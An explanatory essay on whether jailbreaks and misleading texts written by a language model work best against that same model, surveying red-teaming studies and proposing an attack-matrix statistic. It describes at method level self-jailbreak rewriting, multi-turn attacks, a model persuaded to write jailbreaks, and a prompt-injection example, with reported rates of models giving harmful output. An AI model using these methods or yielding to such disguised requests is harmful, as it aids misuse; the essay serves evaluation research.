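# Do attacks written by a language model work best on that same model?

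## What does the claim say, and which terms does it need?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a token). Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and people attack them mostly with text, such as a request phrased to get past a safeguard, an instruction planted in a web page, or a sentence worded so that the program misreads it. Language models can also write these attacks, and developers use them to look for faults in a model before its release, a practice known as red teaming. Developers must therefore choose which model should write the attacks. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, expected a "large overlap" between the faults a model has and those it can find by attacking itself. If that is right, a developer should test each model with a copy of itself,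 and an outsider who obtains a model also obtains the best tool for attacking it.

For example, model A might reword a negative film review to get a language model to label it positive, while keeping the review's meaning. The reworded review is then given to A itself, to a sibling of A from the same developer, and to an unrelated model B. If A labels it positive and B does not, A may be especially vulnerable to its own writing, or it may just be bad at classifying reviews, whoever wrote them.

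Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) ran tests of this sort in *An LLM can Fool Itself*, using Meta's Llama2-7B and the larger Llama2-13B, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. The items came from standard sentence-classification tasks, and the score is the share of items that a model labelled correctly before the rewording and wrongly after it.

| Author model | Target: Llama2-7B | Target: Llama2-13B | Target: GPT-3.5 |
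|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 50.82% | 63.20% (doubtful) | 38.15% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.91% | 73.84% | 48.34% |

The author model writes the attack text and the target model receives it. An attack matrix is a grid of success rates with author models on one side and target models on the other. One cell in the paper's matrix is doubtful because the same task-by-task figures also appear as the result of Llama2-13B attacking itself. The two rows also come from different variants of the method, so comparisons down a column are less exact than comparisons along a row.

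### Three readings of one claim

"Attacks written by a model work best on that model" can mean three different things, and the table above answers them differently.

On the *author reading*, the claim is that a model's text harms that model more than it harms others, so we fix the author and compare targets. This is true of Llama2-7B's text when the other target is GPT-3.5 (50.82% against 38.15%). It is false for GPT-3.5, whose text misled both Llama models more often than it misled GPT-3.5.

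On the *target reading*, we fix the target and compare authors, and the claim is that a model's own text harms it more than any other model's text does. GPT-3.5's text misled both models more often than Llama2-7B's did, so GPT-3.5 fits this reading and Llama2-7B does not.

So each model confirms one reading and contradicts the other. This is because GPT-3.5 was both better at writing misleading text and harder to mislead in these tests. Its row shows that its attacks worked less well on itself than on the other model, while its column shows that they worked better on it than the other model's attacks did.

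The *pairing reading* is a stronger claim. It requires a self-attack advantage, meaning that when author and target are the same model, attacks succeed more often than the author's general strength and the target's general weakness predict. A rough check is to compare the sum of the two self-attack rates with the sum of the two crossed rates in the four undisputed cells for Llama2-7B and GPT-3.5. If strength and weakness simply add up, the sums should match when there is no self-attack advantage, and the self-attack sum should be larger when there is one. The self-attack sum is slightly smaller, at 99.16 compared with 103.06.

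Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, provide a larger case with newer models. *Call of Cthulhu* is a tabletop role-playing game whose rules require a dice roll for risky actions. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 test items in which a player announces an action, often worded to talk the referee out of the roll. Twenty-two models then acted as referee, and a ruling counted as a failure if it differed from the verdict of experienced human referees. GPT models failed on 3.53% of the items from GPT-5.4 and 19.30% of those from the other two models, as though familiarity protected them. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern, failing on 14.89% of the items from Gemini and 3.50% of the rest.

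Comparing targets instead of authors reverses both results. GPT-5.4's items caused failures at an average rate of only 2.11% across all targets, so GPT models failed on them more often than average. Gemini's items averaged 17.00%, so Gemini models failed on them less often than average. After adjusting for each author's strength and each family's robustness, Chen and colleagues found ratios of observed to expected failures of 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini, and no evidence of a systematic effect. The result is limited because "own" here means the same family of models, which is a weaker condition than the same model. Each author also invented its own game situations, so an author's "strength" mixes persuasive wording with hard cases. Even the plainly worded items led to wrongly waived rolls 6.71% of the time when Gemini wrote them and 0.34% when GPT-5.4 did.

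Different questions need different readings. A developer choosing an attacker for one particular model needs the target reading. Someone worried about what a given attacker will damage needs the author reading. Only the pairing reading addresses whether a model has some affinity with its own text.

### Safeguards, attacks and scores

In refusal training, developers take a model that has already learned to predict text and teach it to decline harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) compared models of three sizes. They found that larger models were harder to attack if they had this training, but not if they only had a prompt asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

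A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party hides an instruction in data that the model reads, hoping to divert it from the user's task. For example, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes scientists who hide a request for a favourable review in a paper that a language model will referee. The reworded film reviews and the *Call of Cthulhu* items are neither jailbreaks nor prompt injections. They only mislead, without asking for anything forbidden or carrying a hidden instruction, and refusal training has no obvious bearing on them. A result for one kind of attack may therefore not hold for another.

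Transfer is the success of an attack on a model other than the one it was made for. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) reported high transfer from small open models to several commercial chatbots, but the attacks succeeded on Claude in only 2.1% of cases. If a strong form of the claim about self-attacks were true, model-written attacks would transfer poorly.

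The attack success rate is either the share of attempts in which the target does what the attacker wanted or the share of test cases in which it does so within a fixed number of attempts. The two rates can differ widely. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, an attacker with twenty independent tries at each test case will succeed in about 64% of cases (one minus 0.95 to the twentieth power). Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaks, object to relying on the success rate alone, because an attack with a high rate may not work on a second run and two attacks with equal rates may exploit quite different weaknesses.

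The judge is the model or rule that decides whether an attack succeeded. Judging is trivial for the film reviews because the correct label is known. Kurakin and colleagues use a fixed rule that checks whether the target performed one specific action with the right details. Jailbreaks are harder to score, and the choice of judge can change the conclusion. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) covers attacks that a search procedure evolved against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. When only harmful replies counted as successes, the attacks succeeded 12.3–33.7% of the time on the generation they had evolved against and 1.4–7.9% on the others, which looks like strong specificity. When every reply that was not a refusal counted, the same transferred attacks succeeded 44–46% of the time on Gemma 3 and 49–52% on Gemma 1. An earlier version of the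 paper reported those higher figures as the transfer success rate.

### Perplexity

Explanations of why a model might fall for its own text often appeal to familiarity. Self-preference, the tendency of a model to rate its own text above equally good text from elsewhere, is one candidate. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right),$$

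where $p$ is the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it.

Suppose a model reads "the film dragged" as three tokens and assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, their geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Another model that assigns the same tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 has a perplexity of 10. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model, and a low value means that the text is familiar to that model.

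A model that mostly picks likely tokens will tend to write text that has low perplexity for itself. This may not hold for attacks, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it, and the model writes the attack under an instruction to mislead that the target never sees. The same sentence can have low perplexity for the model as author and high perplexity for that model as target.

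### Three kinds of "own text"

A model's "own" attack may be text that it wrote without any feedback, text that it rewrote after seeing the target's replies, or text that an algorithm tuned on the target. Perez and colleagues went through comparable stages with the same pair of models, so their experiment shows how much this difference matters. Their author model was Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The target was the same model, turned into a chatbot by placing a description of a polite assistant before the conversation. The judge, a classifier for offensive replies, was a smaller relative of Gopher with 1.4 billion parameters.

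Without feedback, Gopher wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The rate rose to 7.7% when its instructions included earlier questions, selected to favor those that had succeeded. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the author's parameters by rewarding questions that draw offensive replies, raised the rate to between 13.9% and 42.3%, depending on how much the training allowed the author to change. At the top of that range, 78% of the questions shared a single word, because the author had learned to exploit one weakness repeatedly. The success rate varied more than tenfold although the author and target were the same throughout.

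When a target's replies are used to refine an attack, that target tends to look the most vulnerable, because the search continued until something worked on it. If a model refines attacks against itself and the same text is then tried on other models, a higher success rate on the original model may reflect only the search. A fair comparison gives every target the same chance to supply feedback, or uses no feedback at all.

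Choosing among drafts by testing them on the target also counts as feedback. Xu, Kong and colleagues had each model produce up to nine rewordings of a sentence and kept one that fooled the target, so even their simple film reviews relied on feedback. Most of the 34 jailbreak methods that Xu, Hu and colleagues compare also need repeated replies from the target.

It is doubtful whether tuned text counts as a model's "own" attack. An algorithm can search for a string of tokens that shifts a model's probabilities in the desired direction. The model whose responses or gradients guide this search is called the source model, and it need not write any of the text. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested strings tuned in this way on Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba. They succeeded roughly 25–36% of the time on larger models in the same family,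 somewhat less on the largest, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. This drop concerns the model used to tune the attack, so it is not evidence about what a model writes when asked to mislead.

### From 2022 to 2026

Perez and colleagues used language models to write test questions because paid human testers were expensive and could cover only a limited range of failures. They also tried a smaller model, a Gopher with 7 billion parameters. Without examples of earlier successes, its questions drew offensive replies 4.3% of the time, against 3.7% for the full model that shared the target's parameters. With examples, at the same setting, the rates were 9.8% and 7.7%. The target's own model therefore showed no advantage over a smaller model from the same family. The experiment included no unrelated model, so it could not show whether the Gopher family as a whole had an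 advantage. The expected "large overlap" was not confirmed, and was supported only by an anecdote in which the question-writing model asked about a particular entity whose email address the target had memorised.

Four years on, language models are routinely used as attackers in safety testing. Kurakin and colleagues report that fixed collections of prompt injections had stopped working on new frontier models by mid-2025, and that later that year attackers that adapt to the target's behaviour broke through defences that had looked sound. By autumn 2026, attacks that people had written for a public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time when replayed on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers' own attacker is a swarm of language-model agents that work in teams, share notes and revise their text after each reply. Every target became easier to divert as the attacking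 model became more capable. A strong attacking model does well against all targets, including itself, so a high self-attack rate in 2026 is weak evidence for the pairing reading until somebody has measured how well the same model attacks other models.

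## Can a model be fooled by text it wrote itself?

The reworded film reviews suggested that a model can be fooled by its own text. Jailbreaks are a harder test because they also have to overcome refusal training. Since 2024, several research groups have used a model to write jailbreaks against itself, and they report success rates from about 5% to 100%.

### Rewriting a request until it works

*GPT-4 Jailbreaks Itself with Near-Perfect Success Using Self-Explanation* (Ramesh, Dou and Xu, 2024) tested GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. When a model refused a request, that same model rewrote it, up to four times. In a second step, the researchers asked the model, in fixed wording, to make its reply more harmful. A human annotator judged that the attacks succeeded for 98% of the requests against GPT-4 and 92% against GPT-4 Turbo. An earlier method,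 in which a smaller model wrote the attacks, had reached 74% and 76% on these targets, but it had no second step.

With two independent tries at each request, rewriting alone succeeded on 68% of the requests for GPT-4 and 54% for GPT-4 Turbo. Adding the second step, again with two tries, raised those rates to 100% and 98%. When the researchers skipped the rewriting and applied the second step to a stock refusal, GPT-4 still produced harmful content in 58% of cases, although no model had written any attack text.

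Ramesh and colleagues also gave each model the other's finished prompts. Few other self-attack studies test the same target with prompts written by a second model.

| Author model | Target: GPT-4 | Target: GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 92% |

The pairing reading predicts higher rates for self-attacks, and the two self-attack rates do add up to 190, against 154 for the two crossed rates. But each model had revised its prompts using only its own replies as feedback, so the search alone could produce a gap of this size. The self-attack rates also match those of the main experiment, so they do not seem to come from a fresh trial of the finished prompts.

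The same attacks also worked well on a model from another developer. Claude 3 Sonnet gave harmful content in 92% of cases with GPT-4 Turbo as the source and in 94% with GPT-4. It still gave harmful content in 60% of cases when the second step started from a stock refusal, so the researchers' own wording again accounts for much of the success.

### Rewriting without feedback

In *Self-HarmLLM*, Kim, Park and Choi (2025) removed the feedback. One session of a model rewrote each of 110 harmful questions once, in vaguer terms, and a separate session of the same model answered the new version. Human evaluators counted a success only if the new question kept the original intent without stating it openly and the reply was harmful. The table gives successes as a share of all 110 questions, with the original questions for comparison.

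| Author and target | Original question | Rewritten from instructions | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 20.9% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.8% | 5.5% | 15.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 43.6% | 33.6% | 40.9% |

GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 were clearly more vulnerable to their own rewritten versions of the questions than to the originals. But the study's headline rates of 33% and 41% come from the DeepSeek model, which answered even more of the original questions.

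Llama 3's totals are low more because it seldom produced an acceptable rewriting than because it resisted the attacks. It produced one for only 13 questions from instructions and 24 with examples, and it gave harmful answers to 6 and 17 of these. GPT-3.5 produced 32 and 51 acceptable rewritings and gave harmful answers to 23 and 36. The questions that a model manages to disguise may be the milder ones, and 13 cases are very few, but a total of 5.5% clearly understates how often Llama 3 gave a harmful answer when the attack was competently written.

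Kim and colleagues also scored the replies with an automatic rule that counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. For the rewritings GPT-3.5 produced from instructions, this rule gave a success rate of 91.8%, compared with 20.9% from the human evaluators. Many replies contained neither a refusal nor harmful content, and many rewritings had lost the intent of the question.

The experiment is based on the idea that a model can best predict which requests it will refuse, and can therefore word a request to just avoid refusal. That would be a reason to expect attacks to work best on the model that wrote them. But the experiment tested each model only on its own rewritings, so a rewriting by Llama 3 might have worked just as well on GPT-3.5.

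### Attacks within a single conversation

Newer studies have reported much higher success rates on much stronger models, but in these studies the attack's author and its target are not clearly separate. *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The target writes material that later requests in the same conversation build on, and a search program with fixed instructions chooses those requests. Three smaller models judged the replies by majority vote. The average success rate was 94.7% on the 520 requests in AdvBench and 94.4% on 200 from HarmBench, another standard collection. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rates, 61.4% on AdvBench and 68.7% on HarmBench.

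Human annotators checked 120 of the replies the judges had flagged as harmful and confirmed 94.2% of them. That agreement is far higher than Kim and colleagues found for their rule. However, the check covered only two of the target models and could not detect harmful replies the judges had missed.

It is less certain that the model wrote the text itself, because the program supplies the opening material if the model declines to write it. Without the harmful examples in that material, the attack still succeeded on every request for GPT-4o and on 97.1% for Claude Sonnet, about the same as with the usual mix. The examples mainly reduced the number of queries needed, from an average of 9.2 to 3.9 on GPT-4o.

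Kulshreshtha and colleagues compared their results with attacks that the target model did not write. The best rival method, in which separate attacking models write the messages, averaged 91.7% on AdvBench and did slightly better than the self-attack on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The self-attack's average was three points higher, but this gap cannot be attributed to self-authorship because the methods differ in much more than which model writes the messages. The gap is also small compared with the inconsistencies in the paper, where two tables give the self-attack rate on DeepSeek-V3 without any added defence as 98.9% and 88.3%.

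Guo, Li and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Involuntary Jailbreak*, replaced the exchange of messages with a single prompt that they wrote themselves. It had each model produce harmful questions and answer them in one reply. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the results. Most leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1, failed in more than 90 of 100 attempts.

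Each attempt asked for ten harmful questions and counted as a success if even one answer was unsafe, which raises the success rate just as repeated tries do. The leading models gave many unsafe answers per attempt, so this threshold alone does not explain their results, but it makes the rates hard to compare with those of other studies. OpenAI's o1 and o3 resisted the attack, though they also tended to refuse a harmless version of the task.

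In the 2026 journal version, Guo and colleagues call the method "self-prompting". It is a self-attack only in a loose sense, because people wrote the attack and the model never received a finished text from an author. The experiment therefore could not compare texts by different authors, so it provides no evidence on whether a model's own attacks work best.

### A robust target or a weak attacker?

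*Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a controlled comparison because it put several attack-writing models through the same procedure. Most commercial models refuse to write jailbreaks, so an experienced human tester at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, talked with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at length until it agreed to help. The same conversation worked on nearly all the other models the researchers tried. Two were left out of the self-attack test because an older version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept refusing and DeepSeek-R1 misunderstood its role.

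Once a model has agreed to help, it plans an attack, talks to the target over several turns and then reads a report from GPT-4o on how the attempt went. It can repeat this cycle up to ten times for each strategy. OpenAI's o3 then decides which apparent successes count, and the attacker never sees its verdicts. The researchers added this check because an attacker might learn to get favorable reports from GPT-4o without really succeeding. o3 also served as an attacker, so it scored some of its own attacks, which could have biased the results.

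In the self-attack test, each model had to devise its own strategies for attacking a fresh copy of itself on 50 HarmBench behaviours, mostly concerning weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and illegal acts. Over twelve months, self-attack success rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models. The paper does not specify whether these are percentage points, so the size of the increases is unclear. From a starting rate of 30%, for example, a relative rise of 66% would bring the rate to about 50%, while a rise of 66 points would bring it to 96%.

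Kritz and colleagues caution that a low self-attack rate can mean either that the target is robust or that the attacker is weak. The rise over time is ambiguous for the same reason, because each new model is both the new attacker and the new target. A developer could leave its safeguards unchanged and still see the rate climb because the new model wrote better attacks.

A model's low success rate against itself can be misleading, because the model may simply be a poor attacker. In a preliminary trial, five models attacked GPT-4o on 50 HarmBench behaviours, using strategies that human testers had devised. Gemini 1.5 Pro and the newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on almost all of them. GPT-4o did much worse against itself because, although it was willing to attack, it wrote poor attacks. Scale AI says that GPT-4o "was not able to red-team". In early results that Scale AI published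 for a larger set of behaviours, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a success rate of 93% against GPT-4o, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had 91%. A developer who had tested GPT-4o only with a copy of itself would have thought it much safer than it was. The researchers had developed their opening conversation on Claude, and a different one might have made GPT-4o a better attacker.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar pattern among Meta's models. Llama 3 8B jailbroke itself on 18% of requests, and the much more capable Llama 3.1 70B did so on 94%. They attribute the difference to how well each model could follow the procedure's instructions, so the smaller model's low rate doesn't prove that it has better safeguards.

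The main comparison tested six attackers against two targets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 200 HarmBench behaviours. Each attacker tried its own ideas first and then eight strategies from human testers. For both targets, the most successful attacker was another developer's model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the harder target, and o3 did best against it, with a success rate of 60.5%, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also one of the six attackers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best against GPT-4o, at 97.5%.

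This contradicts the target reading for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the preliminary trial contradicts it for GPT-4o. The pairing reading could still be true, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have done better against itself than its general strength as an attacker would predict, even though o3 did better against it.

Results on other targets do little to settle the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro both attacked Gemini 1.5 Pro, but almost every attack worked, so any advantage Gemini had in attacking itself would be hard to see. The researchers therefore saw little point in trying stronger attackers. Against o4-mini, o3 was again the most successful attacker, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close behind. Both o3 and o4-mini are OpenAI models, but that may not be why o3 did best, since it also led against Claude.

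### Why a model can write what it then fails to resist

A successful self-attack seems paradoxical if one pictures the model as a single mind that remembers what it intended. But unless somebody adds a memory, a language model carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Its output depends on its parameters and on its context, meaning the text it has been given so far. When author and target are separate sessions of one model, they share the parameters but not the context. If $F$ stands for the model, the first message in the procedure of Kritz and colleagues amounts to

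$$a = F(\text{persuasion},\ \text{guidance},\ \text{goal},\ \text{past failures}), \qquad r = F(a),$$

where $a$ is the attack message and $r$ is the target's reply. The author's context contains the goal and the plan for reaching it. The target's context begins with the message, which appears to come from an ordinary user. To refuse, the target has to work out from the wording what the author knew from the start. A crossword setter who comes across one of their own clues years later can get stuck on it for much the same reason, because they wrote it with the answer in front of them.

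Kim and colleagues' human scores fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 usually refused the original questions, whose purpose was plain, and gave harmful answers to only 4.5% of them. It gave harmful answers to about 71% of the questions it had managed to disguise, even though it had written the disguises itself.

Separate contexts cannot fully explain why a model is fooled by its own text, because the single-conversation attacks succeed without them. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, models such as Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled questions as ones they should refuse and answered them anyway. Kulshreshtha and colleagues argue that safety training suppresses harmful knowledge in replies to direct requests but does not remove it, so an indirect request can still draw it out. Success also depends on what else is in the context. When they added an instruction that put safety above helpfulness,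 their success rate fell from 98.6% to 17.6% on GPT-5.1, but only from 100% to 87.6% on a small Mistral model.

Neither explanation implies that a model is especially vulnerable to its own text. Another model that receives the same message also lacks the instructions behind it, and it may have similar gaps if its developers trained it in a similar way. A model's own attacks would work best on it only if it had information about its weak points that other authors lack. Most self-attack studies cannot detect such an advantage, however high their success rates, because they never have a second author attack the same target using the same procedure.

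## How can one tell whether a model's attacks work best on itself?

Adding a second attack-writing model to a self-attack study helps but is not enough. If model B attacks model A less successfully than A attacks itself, A may be especially vulnerable to its own text, or B may just write worse attacks. To tell which, a researcher also needs to know how well both models' attacks work on B.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is only an estimate, and that researchers must define what it estimates before they compare two rates. Here the quantity to estimate is the self-attack advantage, which no single rate measures.

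### The attack matrix

Write $s(A,B)$ for the success rate of A's texts on target B. Two models give four rates, with the self-attacks on the diagonal.

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| Author A | $s(A,A)$ | $s(A,B)$ |
| Author B | $s(B,A)$ | $s(B,B)$ |

A simple additive model splits each rate into parts. For author $i$ and target $j$,

$$s(i,j)=m+a_i+t_j+p_i\,[i=j]+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

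where $m$ is an overall average, $a_i$ is the author's general strength, and $t_j$ is the target's general weakness. The bracket equals 1 for a self-attack and 0 otherwise, so $p_i$ is the self-attack advantage. The last term covers chance and anything else the model leaves out. The pairing reading amounts to the claim that $p_i$ is usually positive.

Leaving out the chance term, a comparison along A's row gives

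$$s(A,A)-s(A,B)=(t_A-t_B)+p_A,$$

and a comparison down A's column gives

$$s(A,A)-s(B,A)=(a_A-a_B)+p_A.$$

The row comparison therefore mixes the advantage with any difference in how easy the two targets are to attack. If A is 30 points easier to attack than B and the advantage is 3 points, A's texts will do 33 points better on A than on B, and 30 of those points will be unrelated to who wrote them. The transfer ratio, which Xu, Hu and colleagues define as success on a new target divided by success on the source model, has the same flaw. The column comparison holds the target fixed but mixes the advantage with any difference in how well the two models write attacks.

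### The double difference

Adding the two self-attack rates and subtracting the two crossed rates removes both unwanted terms:

$$D=s(A,A)+s(B,B)-s(A,B)-s(B,A)=p_A+p_B.$$

Each author appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does each target, so the authors' overall strength and the targets' overall weakness cancel. Half of $D$ is the two models' average advantage when attacking themselves. With more than two models, one can average $D$ over all pairs. If every model is both an author and a target, half of that average equals the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of all the other cells.

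Ecologists have the same problem when they ask whether a population has adapted to its home. *Local adaptation and rapid evolution of aphids in response to genetic interactions* describes an experiment that puts aphids from different places on trees from those places. The aphids correspond to authors and the trees to targets. One can compare the same aphids on home and foreign trees, or home and foreign aphids on the same trees. According to *Trophic generalism in the winter moth*, the first kind of comparison is likely to mislead when some environments are better than others on average. The same problem arises with language models when some targets are weaker than others.

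Pooling the results of models attacking themselves can also reveal an advantage that separate comparisons miss. *Are local plants the best for ecosystem restoration?* first compared plants garden by garden. The local type was significantly better than all the others for only one of six species, and for three species a foreign type beat the local one in one garden. But when the researchers pooled all six species, plants grew significantly better at home. Attacks written by language models could show the same pattern.

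### A worked example from 2023

PromptAttack, the method that produced the reworded film reviews, is old, and so are the models Xu, Kong and colleagues tested it on. But their paper reports all four rates for GPT-3.5 and Llama2-7B on six sets of test items. These cover film reviews, recognising duplicate questions, and four inference tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The author model rewrote each item under nine instructions, ranging from changing a couple of letters to paraphrasing the whole sentence. A filter rejected rewordings that strayed too far from the original. The table gives success rates in per cent and $D$ in percentage points.

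| Task | GPT-3.5 on itself | GPT-3.5 on Llama2-7B | Llama2-7B on itself | Llama2-7B on GPT-3.5 | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 75.23 | 89.75 | 66.77 | 54.55 | −2.30 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 39.61 | 40.01 | 23.77 | 33.41 | −10.04 |
| Inference (MNLI, matched) | 45.97 | 79.75 | 63.12 | 35.39 | −6.05 |
| Inference (MNLI, mismatched) | 44.10 | 81.37 | 70.84 | 37.24 | −3.67 |
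| Inference (RTE) | 36.12 | 44.05 | 34.79 | 34.48 | −7.62 |
| Inference (QNLI) | 49.00 | 54.54 | 45.62 | 33.83 | +6.25 |
| Average | 48.34 | 64.91 | 50.82 | 38.15 | −3.90 |

The average $D$ equals the slight shortfall found in the rough check of these rates, so this pair shows no self-attack advantage. The result is similar in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures), which account for rates being limited to between 0% and 100%. On that scale, $D$ for the average rates is about −0.17.

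Treating the six tasks as a random sample gives a 95% interval for $D$ of about −10 to +2 points. The interval is rough because two of the tasks are variants of each other. A large advantage for this pair therefore seems unlikely, but a small one is possible.

The only positive $D$ comes from the task with the least stable results, QNLI. There, Llama2-7B's texts fooled Llama2-7B 5–7% of the time when the classification prompt had no worked examples and 83–88% when it included them. Such a shift cancels out of $D$ only if it raises the success rates of both models' texts equally.

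GPT-3.5 saw examples of successful rewording when it wrote its attacks, and Llama2-7B did not. Each model therefore used the variant of the method that gave it the higher self-attack rate. The examples raised GPT-3.5's rate from 42.54% to 48.34%, but would have lowered Llama2-7B's from 50.82% to 40.08%. If a variant strengthens a model's attacks equally against both targets, it cancels out of $D$. If it strengthens self-attacks more, this choice of variants should have made $D$ larger, but $D$ was still negative.

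Measuring how much each model contributes to $D$ is harder, because it requires an outside author or target for comparison. Llama2-13B could have been the outside target, but the success rate of Llama2-7B's texts against it is the doubtful figure in the paper's matrix, so the comparison can't be made unless a later version of the paper corrects that figure.

The paper has two possible substitutes, which give different results. Xu, Kong and colleagues also tried the texts on four classifiers based on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model. GPT-3.5's texts fooled these classifiers about 9 points more often than Llama2-7B's did. If that is GPT-3.5's true lead as an author, the self-attack advantage is about +1 point for GPT-3.5 and −5 for Llama2-7B. The other substitute is AdvGLUE, a collection of misleading sentences that earlier algorithms had tuned against BERT-type models.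 It fooled Llama2-7B 12 points more often than GPT-3.5. If that is the true difference in weakness, the advantage is about −4.5 for GPT-3.5 and +0.6 for Llama2-7B. The two models' advantages add up to −3.9 either way, but it is impossible to tell from the data which model is responsible.

### Floors and ceilings

The double difference can still mislead. The simplest case is when some success rates are close to 0% or 100%. Suppose A writes much stronger attacks than B and is also a weaker target, with any text having twice the odds of success on A that it has on B. B's texts succeed 2% of the time on B and 3.9% on A, while A's succeed 50% of the time on B and 66.7% on A. $D$ is then about 15 points, even though neither model is especially vulnerable to its own texts. If we calculate it in log-odds, $D$ is zero.

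The log-odds scale is not always the right one, and it is undefined at 0% and 100%. If the two scales disagree, the result depends on an assumption about how strength and weakness combine. Test cases of medium difficulty reduce this problem, and PromptAttack's average rates, all between 38% and 65%, are in a good range. Neither scale can recover an advantage hidden by a ceiling effect, as with the attacks on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

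### Selected texts and feedback

Selecting texts that have already worked on their author can produce a large $D$ even when attacks work no better on their author than on other models. Suppose that every draft has a 50% chance of success on any target, whoever wrote it. Each author writes up to four drafts and keeps the first that works on itself. If the researchers count that success, the self-attack rate is about 94%, because all four drafts fail only one time in sixteen. The chosen text still has a 50% chance of working on the other model, so with two such authors, $D$ is nearly 88 points.

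Running the finished texts again on fresh copies of both models would remove this effect if the successes were pure luck. But a draft that worked may also suit some peculiarity of the model used to select it. That part of the gap would remain after a second run, but it comes from the search, and another author who received the same feedback might have found an equally good text.

For GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, whose transferred prompts Ramesh and colleagues reported, $D$ is +36 points. With 50 requests per cell, and assuming the cells are independent, the 95% interval is roughly 17 to 55 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result. However, the interval doesn't correct for the bias that arises because each model used its own replies as feedback.

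Xu, Kong and colleagues reduced this bias by trying all nine rewordings on each new target and choosing again, so they could count a rewording that worked on a new target even if it had failed on the model that wrote it.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues use a comparison by Huang and colleagues to show how much the number of attempts matters. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for another. For the first, they generated 392 replies to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. For the second, they generated a single reply. An attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

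Extra attempts on the diagonal of an attack matrix would raise self-attack success rates, just as a real self-attack advantage would. Each case therefore needs the same number of attempts, but even that may not make the comparison fair. For example, if the single-attempt self-attack rates are 10% and 30% and both crossed rates are 20%, $D$ is zero. With ten independent attempts per case, the self-attack rates become 65% and 97% and the crossed rates 89%, so $D$ falls to about −16 points. Researchers should therefore record every attempt and report single-attempt rates alongside any rate based on the best of several.

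Repeating the original request is also a useful baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, at a setting that made its replies highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier evaluation by Chu and colleagues had reached 88% on the same model, though with a different judge. In an attack matrix, the original requests can serve as an extra row that doesn't belong to any of the models writing the attacks.

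### Authors that refuse to attack

Some models decline to write attacks, and others write unusable ones. If researchers count these cases as failures, all the scores in that author's row fall, and in simple cases the effect cancels out of $D$. If they exclude these cases instead, each author ends up with a different set of requests, which matters because a model may be willing to write attacks on the same topics where it is lenient as a target.

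Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 60% of requests about fraud and 20% of requests about weapons, while model B gives them to 20% of requests about fraud and 60% of requests about weapons. These rates are the same whoever wrote the request. If A will write attacks only about fraud and B only about weapons, each model's attacks succeed 60% of the time on itself and 20% on the other. $D$ is then +80 points, even though each model's attacks work no better on itself than another author's attacks on the same topic would.

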